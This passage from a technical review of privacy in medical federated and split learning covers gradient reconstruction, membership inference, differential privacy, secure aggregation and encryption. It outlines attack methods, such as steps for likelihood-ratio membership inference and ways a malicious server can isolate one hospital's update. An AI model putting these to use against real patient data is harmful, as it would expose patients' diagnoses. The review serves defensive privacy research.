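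The vessel pattern stays much the same for years and differs between people, much like a fingerprint. Comparing vessel patterns is therefore a better test of privacy than SSIM, because it shows whether someone with another photograph of the patient could match it to the reconstruction. How much the 92% means for a working consortium depends on how many photographs went into each update, since Hatamizadeh's team found a leak in retinal images only from the client with one photograph. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review for eye specialists, cites the result as a reason to call federated learning "privacy-enhancing rather than privacy-complete".

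#### Adding noise to the update

Clinics can add random noise to an update before sending it, but results from tests on medical data differ on how much they need. Hatamizadeh et al. set the noise level by finding the value that 95% of the update's entries stayed below in size and multiplying it by a chosen factor. The client with a single image kept leaking in most rounds until the factor reached about 25, which made the noise far larger than nearly all of the update's entries. The network's accuracy fell as the noise grew. Clients with more images were safe without any noise.

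When Wang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the gradient, the SSIM of their blood-cell reconstructions fell only from 0.578 to 0.523. The relative strength of that noise depends on the size of the gradients, which varies greatly between networks. Nielsen and colleagues report that their retinal reconstructions retained substantial information even with differential privacy, a more formal way of setting the noise.

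### How likely reconstruction is in practice

Several recent reviews have concluded that early demonstrations exaggerated the danger. Valadi and colleagues include their own work in this group, along with *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested the main families of attack. Most of Valadi's team work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, so they have some stake in the conclusion. But their experiments favored the attacker. The attacker always knew the label, and in all but one experiment each update came from a single image and a single step. The team also chose target images that were easy to reconstruct.

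A failed attack proves little by itself, since the search may just have got stuck. So they built a test that shows whether the gradient gives the search anything to follow. It uses the real image, which an attacker wouldn't have:

1. Blend the real image x* with random noise x₀ to make a path from one to the other: x(α) = (1 − α)·x₀ + α·x*, with α rising from 0 to 1.
2. At points along the path, measure how much a small step towards the real image improves the match with the clinic's gradient.
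3. Try ten random steps of the same length from the same point.
4. Record how often at least one random step does better than the step towards the real image.

A rate near 0 means the gradient consistently favours the real image, and a rate near 1 means it gives an attacker starting from noise no useful guidance. The test takes about a tenth as much computation as a single attack.

They applied it to three object detectors, networks that find and mark items in a picture, as a hospital's software might mark nodules on a scan. The pictures were everyday photographs.

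| Detector | Rate in training mode | Rate in inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The results of the full attacks were consistent with these rates. All three detectors resisted the attacks in training mode, and in inference mode only YOLOv8-nano allowed an attack to recover a faint but visible image. A low rate doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed, since two classification networks, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, resisted despite rates of 0.09 and 0.01 on small images. A clinic could in principle run the test on its own images before joining a consortium, but so far the test works only at low resolution. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, it gave a rate of 0 for every classifier, including those that resisted the full attack.

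Small design choices greatly affected what the attack recovered. The pre-activation version of ResNet-18 normalises each block's input before the convolution, whereas the original, post-activation version normalises after it. The two are equally deep and wide. With batches of 16 small photographs and clients in training mode, the attack recovered recognisable content from the pre-activation network and nothing meaningful from the other. The SSIM scores were 0.054 and 0.041 respectively, so Valadi and colleagues had to judge the reconstructions by eye.

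Of five modern classifiers tested on full-size photographs, only Swin-T leaked part of the image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction almost to noise. Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of search is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned networks, even when the batch contains a single image.

They limit that conclusion to attackers without learned knowledge of what the images look like, so it doesn't cover attacks like GradInvDiff, which used diffusion models, or Nielsen's, which used public retinal images. It also excludes malicious servers, and it doesn't cover tables because they studied only images. They warn that common medical-imaging networks, which are often small, low-resolution or pre-activation, resemble the designs they found vulnerable. The ResNet-18 in Hatamizadeh's test was more resistant than its size suggests, perhaps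 partly because the standard version is post-activation.

#### When the attacker designs the network

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gives the server a generative model and some influence over the network's design, two of the advantages that Valadi's team left out. The paper studies low-rank fine-tuning of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. In low-rank fine-tuning, a client freezes a large pretrained network and trains only small add-on matrices. This saves computing and sends the server a much smaller update, so one might expect it to leak less.

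The network leaked less at first. The attacking server's reconstructions often had the right patches in the wrong places, because the update contained little information about position. The server then added a small set of trainable numbers to each block of the network to mark where each patch belongs, and used the gradients of these numbers to arrange the patches. SSIM, a measure of similarity between images, rose from 0.34 to 0.79 for reconstructions of single small photographs and from 0.24 to 0.585 for celebrity faces of 128 by 128 pixels.

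The server in this attack still counts as honest-but-curious because it announces the design before training, follows the protocol and sends no false weights. Inspecting the weights for tampering therefore wouldn't reveal the attack. The additions also improve the network's performance, so the clinics would have a good reason to accept them. The same difficulty arises when a researcher chooses a shallow cut in split learning.

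Larger updates still helped protect the client. SSIM was 0.628 with four images in the batch, but the added numbers made much less difference at 16 and 32. When clients held 16 images and took several local steps, SSIM was between 0.22 and 0.24. Strong noise reduced it to 0.03 but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Limiting the size of the gradient without adding noise left SSIM at 0.77. The attack also needed a generator trained on similar images, and Badiya and colleagues used no medical images.

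The disagreement about reconstruction is mostly about conditions, and for hospitals the most important one is how much data goes into each update. Nobody has yet shown that an honest server can recover a recognisable scan from an update when a large hospital trains on hundreds of scans before sending it. The risk is much higher for a small clinic that sends an update after one training step on a handful of images. The server's operator often chooses the batch size, the number of local steps and the architecture, but clinics could protect themselves by setting a minimum number of patients per update in their own software.

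### Tables and clinical notes

Requiring a minimum number of patients per update would protect tabular records much less if the server is malicious. The attack by Diana and colleagues recovered 2,048 records from updates that were each computed on all 2,048, and it exploits fully connected networks, which are common for tabular data. Refusing suspicious weights from the server would protect the clinics better than using a larger batch.

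An honest-but-curious server would have a harder time with tables. The passive algebraic attacks work only when the batch has fewer patients than the record has fields, and a typical table might have 40 fields. The server can run the 2019 kind of search instead, but it can't tell by eye whether the result is correct, as the false 77-year-old showed. In 2023, Mark Vero and colleagues ran the search 10 to 30 times and trusted only the quarter of the fields that varied least between runs. Diana and colleagues object that the results are still noisy and incomplete, and that agreement between runs doesn't prove a value correct.

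Tabular data may look safer than it is, because failed and successful attacks produce equally plausible records. Still, the risk from passive attacks falls quickly as the batch grows. The hospital pilot that Valadi's team cite as their motivation worried the Swedish privacy authority. That pilot also involved tabular models, so the team's reassuring results on images don't settle the privacy concern.

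Reconstructing text is different because every input comes from a fixed vocabulary. A language model starts by looking up a list of numbers for each word. If the clinics train that lookup table, the update reveals which words were in the batch, much as in the example from McMahan et al. (2016). For a clinical note, those words might include a drug, a diagnosis and a surname.

Low-rank fine-tuning normally freezes the lookup table, so the word list no longer appears in the update. The server can still use the vocabulary to narrow down which words might have produced the gradients, and Badiya and colleagues list several attacks on language models that do this. One of them, DAGER, works under low-rank fine-tuning only when the text has no more tokens (words or pieces of words) than the rank of the add-on matrices. Badiya's team used ranks from 16 to 128 in their image experiments. A full discharge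 letter would usually be too long for DAGER at those ranks, but a one-line triage note might be short enough.

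## Detecting who took part, and limiting it with differential privacy

An attacker who can't rebuild a patient's record may still be able to tell whether a hospital trained on it. Security researchers call this membership inference. The attacker already has all or part of the record.

The harm in detecting that someone was in the training data depends on who could have been in it. If five hospitals train on every chest X-ray they took last year, detection reveals only that the person had a chest X-ray, but if they train on patients of their HIV clinics, it reveals an HIV infection. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a published model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so anyone who could match a person's blood results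 to that data would learn the diagnosis. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) raises the same concern about models trained on tissue slides from cancer patients.

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, consider the attack to be of very low practical relevance, because someone who already has a patient's scan learns little more from it. That is a fair point about full scans, but Knolle's team also tested attackers who had only part of a record. In emergency-department data, the attacker knew basic facts such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. In heart tracings, the attacker had one of the twelve leads, roughly what a smartwatch records. These attacks generally did worse, but some patients remained easy to detect. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025)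 considers a patient to be at significant risk if an attacker needs to supply a prompt that identifies them, such as a unique diagnosis, to detect membership.

### Comparing networks trained with and without a record

Networks tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on, so the simplest attack treats high confidence as a sign of membership. It often fails because some records are easy. A textbook case of pneumonia gets a confident prediction from any good network. Stronger attacks therefore ask what the network would have done without this particular record:

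1. The attacker trains reference networks on similar data, some with the record and some without it.
2. The attacker runs the record through each one and notes its confidence in the correct diagnosis.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the confidences from networks trained with the record, and another to the rest.
4. The attacker runs the record through the real network once and calculates which curve makes the result more likely.

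If c is the real network's confidence, the attacker calculates:

Λ = p(c | trained with the record) / p(c | trained without it)

A large Λ points to membership. If the two curves have averages μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the AUC for that record is:

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and including an ordinary scan in training raises the average confidence score from 2.0 to 2.1. The AUC is then 0.53, barely better than guessing. If including an unusual scan raises the average from 2.0 to 4.0, because the network has few similar scans to learn from and depends more on this one, the AUC is 0.92.

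### Why the false-positive rate matters

Suppose 500 of a district's 100,000 adults took part in a study, and an attacker with data on all 100,000 tries to identify the participants. One test correctly flags 60% of participants and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. That is 300 participants and 9,950 other people, so only about 3% of those flagged took part. A second test flags only 10% of participants but wrongly flags just one in 10,000 of everyone else. That is 50 participants and about 10 other people, so about five in six of those flagged took part. The second test is far more dangerous to the people it flags, even though it identifies fewer participants.

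An attack can reliably identify a few participants and still have a low average accuracy. For example, an attack that recognises one participant in a hundred with certainty and guesses about everyone else is right only 50.25% of the time on a test with equal numbers of participants and non-participants. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of participants the attack catches) at a low, fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%.

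### What the server can detect from each hospital's update

A federated server has an advantage over an outsider because it receives a separate update from every hospital in every round. Raggio and colleagues used these updates in an attack called FedMIA, which they tested on their network for turning brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. The attack calculates the gradient that a candidate scan would produce in the current network, then measures how closely the direction of that gradient matches each hospital's update. The other hospitals' scores provide a baseline for a scan that was not in the training data, and a much higher score for the target hospital suggests that the scan was in that hospital's data.

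In the last round, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 at all four centres. The reconstruction attack on the same network had recovered only the rough shape of a head, so an update can reveal that a patient took part even when the patient's image can't be recovered from it.

Having the original MRI and CT scans helped the attacker, as did the small number of patients at each centre (14 to 29). Differences between scanners may also have raised the score, because a scan from one hospital's machine would probably match that hospital's update better than other hospitals' updates even if the hospital had not trained on it. Secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates, reduced the AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56.

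de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, attacked networks from an exercise run by NIST, the US standards agency. Four clients had trained on the genes of soybean plants, which stood in for sensitive genetic data, to predict the colour of the seed coat. The attacker was the server, working with one dishonest client, and could only submit records to each client's network and read its predictions.

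The detailed results are for the dishonest client attack, in which the attacker knew the right answers. A test based on the network's loss found 12 of its 13 training records at a false-positive rate of 1%, and all 13 at 3%. Each record had 125,767 gene variants, and the clients trained for 100 passes through very little data, so the networks had largely memorised it. A large hospital's network would probably leak less.

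### What the finished network gives away

Federated learning and split learning change how hospitals train a network, but not what the finished network retains from the training records. Knolle's team point out that keeping records at the hospitals gives no protection against attacks on the finished network. Anyone who can submit a record and see the prediction can attempt such an attack.

Researchers audited seven large medical datasets, including images, heart tracings and health records. For each dataset, they trained 200 networks on random halves of the patients and calculated an AUC for every record. Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, since detecting one record is enough to detect the patient. The average attack did little better than guessing, but a small group of patients in every dataset was highly vulnerable.

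Larger networks put more patients at risk. On a set of skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero in the smallest network to one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in ten in the next three. The last network also made much better diagnoses, partly because its developers had first trained it on more than 14 million ordinary photographs. Hospitals therefore have a good medical reason to choose the type of network that exposes more of their patients.

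In the audit's emergency-department data, Medicaid patients' share of the most vulnerable 1% of records was 126% higher than their share of the whole dataset. The share was 31% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for cancer patients. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes that group size explains part of this pattern, which makes sense because each record influences the network more when there are few like it.

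Knolle's audit required hundreds of networks, but a real attack can take much less computation. In another experiment, the team attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using one ready-made reference network, one query per patient and no graphics processor. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members and non-members came from different hospitals' collections, so these scores aren't comparable with those from the usual test.

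In a small study, an attack on a trained network can detect who took part better than the network detects disease. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, trained a network to detect autism from the brain scans of 871 people at 17 sites. The network detected autism with an AUC of 0.61, while an attack on it detected who was in the training data with an AUC of 0.71.

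Results for language models also depend on the amount of data. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC near 0.9 for an attack on small fine-tuned models, but near 0.5 for attacks on large pretrained ones. Clinics that fine-tune a model on their own notes may be closer to the first case. However, *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found only limited leakage from one model that answers clinical questions.

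### Differential privacy and how to train with it

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of a computation. A training method M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The training procedure M must involve randomness, since otherwise one record could change the result with certainty. A small ε means that training with or without the record produces any given result with nearly the same probability. δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails, and researchers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

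The standard method for training this way is DP-SGD, in which each step works as follows:

1. The hospital picks a random batch of records.
2. It calculates a separate gradient g for each record.
3. It shortens any gradient whose length is above a limit C, by calculating g · min(1, C/‖g‖).
4. It adds the gradients together, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry.
5. It divides by the expected batch size and updates the weights as usual.

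Step 3, called clipping, limits how much one patient can change the network. If C is 1, a typical gradient of length 0.6 stays the same, but a gradient of length 5 from a patient with a rare disease shrinks to length 1. The noise then masks the remaining influence. Each training step reveals a little more about the patients, so software called an accountant tracks the total ε, known as the privacy budget.

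The limit set by differential privacy holds whatever else the attacker knows, and further analysis of the trained network cannot weaken it. The method does rule out some network designs, including batch normalisation, which mixes records together before the network calculates their gradients. De Carvalho Bertoli's differentially private networks therefore used a different kind of normalisation.

### How far epsilon limits detection

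The definition gives a direct limit on membership inference. Let S be all the results that would make the attacker answer "yes". If the record was in the training data, the probability of a result in S is the true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). So:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The table shows the highest possible true-positive rate, with δ small enough to ignore.

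| ε | When 1% of non-members are false positives | When 0.01% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.5% |
| 8 | No limit | 29.8% |
| 10 | No limit | No limit |

With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most 2.7% of participants. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula's limit at the same false-positive rate is far above 100% and therefore useless. For an attacker who accepts only one false positive in 10,000, the limit is about 30%.

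By the same calculation, if an attacker starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that someone took part, seeing the network could raise that to at most 2.7% with ε = 1 and at most 97% with ε = 8.

These limits are looser than necessary when the noise is Gaussian, as in DP-SGD. For a single noisy release with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, an exact calculation gives a maximum true-positive rate of about 25% at a false-positive rate of 1%. This restricts an attacker, but could still let them flag participants about 25 times as often as other people. A hospital should therefore ask for the exact curve of maximum true-positive rate against false-positive rate, as well as the value of ε.

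### One record, one patient or one hospital

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, but patients often have several. In the worst case, ε grows in proportion to the number of records, so a patient with eight X-rays could have an ε of 8 when the hospital reports an ε of 1. Knolle's team saw a milder version of this with ε = 1 for each record, when the attack detected some patients more reliably than the limit for a single record allowed.

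In their 2023 preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller's team acknowledged that they couldn't calculate a privacy guarantee for each patient on their largest dataset, because it has no record of which images belong to the same person. A hospital usually knows which records belong to each patient, so it can combine all of them into one gradient before clipping it.

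A consortium could also try to hide whether a whole hospital took part by clipping each hospital's entire update and adding noise to it. This works well with a million phones, because the noise is small compared with the sum of so many updates, but badly with a few hospitals. When Ubaida and colleagues had each of their 17 sites clip its update and add noise, the AUC of the federated network fell from 0.63 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The reported ε was still about 58, which they say understates the true value. Most consortia publish their members' names anyway, so protecting patients is usually the more useful goal.

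Protection depends just as much on who adds the noise. If the hospitals send exact updates and the server adds noise to the average, people who later use the network learn less, but the server has already seen the originals. If the hospitals need protection from the researcher running the server, each hospital must add noise before sending its updates. When each of K hospitals adds enough noise to protect its own patients, the total noise is √K times as large as if one trusted party added it, or twice as large for four hospitals.

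In *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) have each hospital attack its own images, then add more noise for those that are easiest to reconstruct. On COVID-19 images with ε = 1, accuracy was 59%, compared with 42% and 45% for two earlier methods. The method doesn't provide the standard differential privacy guarantee, because less vulnerable images get weaker protection. It also identifies vulnerable images using only one kind of attack, and a different attack might succeed on others.

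### Why a weak guarantee can still stop reconstruction

Membership inference needs only one bit of information, whether a patient took part. Reconstructing a scan requires far more, so noise too weak to hide a patient's participation may still prevent reconstruction. Ziller and colleagues tested this on three medical datasets, using a server that chose a network design in which the gradient is a copy of the image. Without noise, the attack recovered every image. It recovered none when ε was set to a billion on the two smaller datasets and a trillion on the largest, although values that large give no meaningful privacy guarantee. But at ε = 10¹⁵, it rebuilt 39% of the liver images with an SSIM of at least 0.9.

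They counted an image as recovered only if its SSIM was above 0.8, and they assumed an attacker with no knowledge of what medical images look like. Some of the same researchers later dropped that assumption in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024). In this attack the server receives the patient's image with noise added, so they used a diffusion model, which is designed to remove noise, and got much better reconstructions.

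Schwethelm's team measured protection as the clipping limit C divided by the noise multiplier σ, where a lower ratio means more noise. At ratios of 20 and below, the details of the reconstructions began to change, but an attacker could still often make out general features such as a person's gender. At 5 or less, the reconstructions were unrelated to the originals. The team also showed that an attacker could tell which details were real by generating several reconstructions and keeping what they had in common.

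The attacker's knowledge of similar images made a large difference. A diffusion model trained on everyday photographs did less well on chest X-rays, though its results were still reasonable when there was little noise. A model trained on X-rays would probably have done better. *Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (2024) similarly found that noise that completely stopped the 2019 gradient search did not stop an attack with a diffusion model.

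Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, took a mathematical approach that covers every possible attack, including one by someone who knows all the other training records. If h is the uncertainty about an image before training, and γ is the most that training can reveal about it, both in bits, then leaving out a small correction:

ρ² ≥ (m / (2πe·V)) · 2^(2(h − γ)/m)

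Here m is how many numbers describe the image and V is their total variance. ρ compares the attacker's error with the error from guessing the average image every time, so 1 means the attacker learned nothing useful. The limit still ruled out accurate reconstruction at values of ε above 10 on handwritten digits, photographs and faces. But it applies to the average over all images, so an unusual patient could be much more exposed than the limit suggests, and it hasn't been worked out for medical scans.

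The number of patients matters here too. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) studied networks adapted to a new task using only 10 or 40 images. Stopping its reconstruction attack on handwritten digits required ε below about 7.2 with 10 images and 6.0 with 40, and the noise this required severely damaged accuracy.

A very large ε is therefore better than no noise, and Ziller and colleagues call it negligent to train on sensitive data without differential privacy. They also warned in 2023 that their results don't justify arbitrarily large values of ε, because future attacks may be stronger. When participation in a cohort is itself the secret, a very large ε gives almost no protection.

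### What the noise costs in accuracy

The table shows how well Ziller's networks performed at different values of ε. RadImageNet has 1.3 million scans, the skin set has about 10,000 photographs and the liver set has 131 CT scans. The first two columns give a correlation score, where 0% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The last two columns give the overlap between the area the network marked and the true area.

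| ε | RadImageNet | Skin lesions | Liver | Liver tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 15.6% | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 37.5% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| A billion (RadImageNet: a trillion) | 70.8% | 52.0% | 91.2% | 29.7% |
| No noise | 71.8% | 51.7% | 91.6% | 28.4% |

On the largest dataset, even ε = 1 lowered performance by only about seven points. On the liver scans, ε = 1 made the network useless for finding tumours, and ε = 8 was hardly better. Performance drops more on small datasets because each batch contains a larger share of the patients and the network has to be trained on them more times, so keeping the same ε takes more noise.

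In the soybean tests, a privacy budget tight enough to stop the attacks also made the network too inaccurate to be useful. At ε = 10, neither of the two attacks found any of the 13 training records at false-positive rates of up to 3%. But when de Carvalho Bertoli simulated a more realistic federated run, the network was only 16% to 47% accurate on a task with four possible answers. At ε = 200, accuracy was mostly 83% to 85%, compared with about 93% without noise, and the better attack still found 4 of the 13 records at a false-positive rate of 1%.

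*Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review, reports that ε values from 1 to 5 typically keep accuracy adequate. That fits the RadImageNet results but not those from the smaller datasets. The review also found that researchers usually based ε on earlier papers or their own accuracy tests, with little clinical justification and rarely any input from patients. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* treats the choice of ε as a policy decision, which engineers can inform by measuring accuracy and attack success at each value.

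Accuracy can also fall more for some patients than for others. Clipping shortens long gradients the most, and these often come from cases that are difficult for the network. Noise can obscure a pattern that only a few patients share. Ziller's team note that rare classes often lose more accuracy than others. Private training may therefore give the least accurate diagnoses to the patients who most need protection from membership inference. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* cites work showing that private training can either preserve or erode fairness, so this outcome isn't inevitable. Before choosing ε, a consortium should compare diagnostic accuracy for each patient group, because an overall score could hide a serious loss in one of them.

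### Why noisy training did not stop hijacking in split learning

DP-SGD limits what a network's weights reveal about its training records. In split learning, the server also receives each patient's activations, which the noise in the weight updates doesn't protect.

Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks Against Differentially Private Split Learning*, repeated the attack in which a malicious server sends false gradients to steer the client's layers, but had the client clip those gradients and add noise before updating its weights. The attacker tried to reconstruct handwritten digits.

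With ε = 10, the reconstructions were poor after 10,000 training steps but very close to the originals after 100,000. With ε = 0.5, the error was much higher after 100,000 steps but still falling. Gawron and Stubbings concluded that the noise could at most delay the attack. Any method that lets the clinic's layers learn a medical task also lets them learn the attacker's task, and the clinic then sends the server the exact activations those layers produce for each patient. An honest-but-curious server would receive the same unprotected activations.

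A clinic could add noise to the activations instead, but a strong privacy guarantee would conflict with the purpose of the network, because the guarantee would have to make any two patients hard to tell apart, including one who is ill and one who is healthy. With ε = 1 and half the patients ill, a server that received one noisy message per patient could correctly guess whether a patient was ill at most 73% of the time. The clinic would also send activations for the same patient many times during training, and each message would use up more of the privacy budget.

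Gawron and Stubbings also tried compressing pictures of celebrities' faces before training, keeping only a few of the main patterns of variation. The attacker's reconstructions no longer identified the person, but they could still show some distinctive features. In a hospital, the compression would have to keep whatever the diagnosis depends on, so the server might still infer the diagnosis even if it couldn't recognise the scan.

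## Hiding the clinics' messages with cryptography and secure hardware

Adding noise hides individual patients by making the shared numbers less accurate. Cryptography can keep the numbers accurate, or nearly so, and let the server compute with them without being able to read them. The overhead depends on what the server has to compute. It is low in federated learning, where the server only adds up the hospitals' updates. Split learning has a very high overhead because the server has to run part of the network on each patient's activations.

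### Adding up updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the hospitals' updates without learning any individual update. Suppose three hospitals hold updates of 5, 3 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number called a mask: 10 for the first and second hospitals, −7 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

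| Hospital | Update | Masks applied | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | +10, −7 | 8 |
| Second | 3 | −10, +2 | −5 |
| Third | 4 | +7, −2 | 9 |

The server adds 8, −5 and 9 and gets 12, the same total as the unmasked values 5, 3 and 4, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

A real update has millions of entries, and each needs its own masks. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed a version for phones at Google, described in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. The clients round their updates to whole numbers in a fixed range and draw the masks evenly from that range. Totals that go past the end of the range wrap round to the start, so a masked number is equally likely to be any value in the range and reveals nothing by itself. Each pair of clients agrees only on a short secret, which both computers expand into the same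 long list of masks.

Masking adds little traffic in a small group. By Bonawitz's formula, four hospitals that each send 27 million 16-bit numbers would send about 12.5% more data with masks than without. The server can compute the total number of records by the same method, so it doesn't need each hospital's count.

Raggio and colleagues measured no extra computing time or traffic with their four centres, and the synthetic CT scans were as good as before. Their membership attack lost most of its power, but one centre's AUC fell to 0.23, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. An attacker who reversed every answer would have scored 0.77 there. The low AUC may be due to chance, as the centre had only 15 patients. They also reran an attack that needs each hospital's own update, but did not test one designed to work on the sum of the updates.

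### When a hospital drops out

Suppose the third hospital loses its connection after agreeing on its masks. The server has 8 and −5, which add up to 3 instead of 8 because nothing cancels the masks shared with the third hospital. To handle such dropouts, each hospital splits its secrets into pieces and gives one to each of the others, so that a large enough group can rebuild them. The remaining hospitals help the server rebuild the missing masks and correct the total.

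This repair can expose a hospital's update. If the third hospital's message was only late, the server now has both the message, 9, and the masks that hid it, so it can work out the update, 4. A server could also do this on purpose by falsely reporting that a hospital had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each hospital add a second, private mask. The others will help the server rebuild either a hospital's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

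The number of hospitals needed to rebuild a secret depends on how much the consortium trusts the server. It must be more than half of the hospitals if the server follows the protocol, two thirds if the server might lie about who dropped out, and four fifths if it can also read the memory of some participants. For a consortium of 15, that means 8, 10 or 12 hospitals. A higher threshold tolerates fewer dropouts, but hospitals have more reliable connections than phones and can repeat a failed round.

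*DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version, SecAgg+, in which each client shares masks with only some of the others. In the original method, the server's work grows with the square of the number of clients. This growth matters for thousands of phones but less for ten hospitals, which form only 45 pairs.

### How secure aggregation fails

If the second and third hospitals tell the server that their updates were 3 and 4, the server can subtract these from the total of 12 and learn the first hospital's update. No protocol that reveals the total can prevent this. If only one of them colludes, the server learns the sum of the other two updates. In a consortium of two, either hospital can work out the other's update on its own, because the server sends the average back to both.

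Secure aggregation also gives weak protection when few sites take part. The sum of several updates resembles a single update from a larger batch, so attacks on batches still apply to it. If three clinics each take one step on four patients, the server receives the combined gradient of 12 patients, a batch only three times larger than each clinic's own. With a thousand phones, secure aggregation hides each person among a thousand others.

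A malicious server can tamper with the list of participants. If it invents two hospitals and puts them in a group with a real one, it knows two of the three updates and can calculate the third. It could also replace the hospitals' keys with its own as it passes them on. Bonawitz and colleagues accepted this second risk because phones have no independent way to check each other's identity. Hospitals can check independently and exchange keys directly before the study starts.

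The server can also learn one hospital's update by altering the model it sends out. If it sends one hospital the normal network and the others a version whose neurons never switch on, the others' gradients are zero and the sum is the first hospital's update. Hospitals can detect this before training by comparing short digital fingerprints of the weights they received. That check wouldn't catch a server that sends everyone the same malicious weights. The attack by Diana and colleagues, which isolates single records within a large batch, should in principle work on a sum as well, although the server wouldn't know which hospital a recovered record came from.

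Secure aggregation also makes it harder to notice a hospital whose data are faulty or sabotaged. When Raggio's team replaced one centre's scans with noise, the average error at the other centres rose from 87–119 Hounsfield units (the scale used for CT scans) to more than 740. Taking the median of the updates instead of the average brought the error back to 85–131. But a server needs to see each update to calculate a median, so a consortium using ordinary secure aggregation can't use this defence.

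### Encrypting federated updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. If two hospitals encrypt 5 and 3, the server can add the encrypted versions, and whoever holds the secret key can decrypt the result to get 8. Unlike secure aggregation, this can hide the total from the server as well.

The difference matters in splitfed, where a fed server averages the weights of the clinics' layers. Secure aggregation would hide each clinic's weights but still show the server the average, which every clinic then uses in the next round. A researcher who receives both this average and the activations has what they need to invert the activations. With homomorphic encryption, the clinics can decrypt the average themselves. But if they all use the same secret key, one dishonest clinic could give that key to the server.

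*HADES* (2026) encrypts only part of a federated model. The hospitals agree on which input features need protection, and a separate sub-network handles those features. Its weights and gradients stay encrypted throughout training. The hospitals have to choose the features carefully, because an unencrypted field may reveal a protected one. For example, a patient's medication could reveal their HIV status.

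### Why split learning needs more than a sum

In split learning, as *TL++* (2026) describes it, the server has to finish the computation for each record and return a gradient for that record's activations. The server couldn't do this if clinics masked the activations so that only their sum was readable.

Suppose two patients have activations of −3 and 5, and the server's next step turns negative numbers into zero. The correct outputs are 0 and 5. The server would see only the sum, 2, so it would output 2 and couldn't tell how to split that between the patients. It therefore needs either the separate activations or a way to compute on them while they stay hidden.

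### Encrypting the activations

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Most of this work uses a scheme called CKKS, which can only add and multiply, and gives approximate results. Other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, must be approximated with additions and multiplications. Each multiplication uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, either the computer must refresh the encrypted numbers, which is slow, or the key holder must decrypt and re-encrypt them.

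*Split Ways* (2023) avoided most of these problems by giving the server a single layer that only computes weighted sums. The client ran everything else on heartbeat recordings from an electrocardiogram, which the network sorted into five types. But Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023), in *Split Without a Leak*, showed that this protocol leaked the activations it was meant to hide. During the backward pass, the client sent two unencrypted gradients, one for the server's outputs and one for its weights. For a single record, they are related by:

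∂L/∂W = δ · aᵀ

Here δ is the output gradient and a is the list of activations. The server has every value in this equation except a, so it can solve for a. With several records in a batch, each position in the activations gives five equations, one for each heartbeat type, and one unknown for each record. Nguyen and colleagues had the server request batches of five and recovered activations that looked much like the client's, with parts that resembled the original heartbeat. The batches of four that *Split Ways* used would normally leak too, since five equations are enough to find four unknowns.

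In their own version, the client sends only the output gradient, and the server works out the weight gradient in encrypted form. As published, this still seems to leave two leaks:

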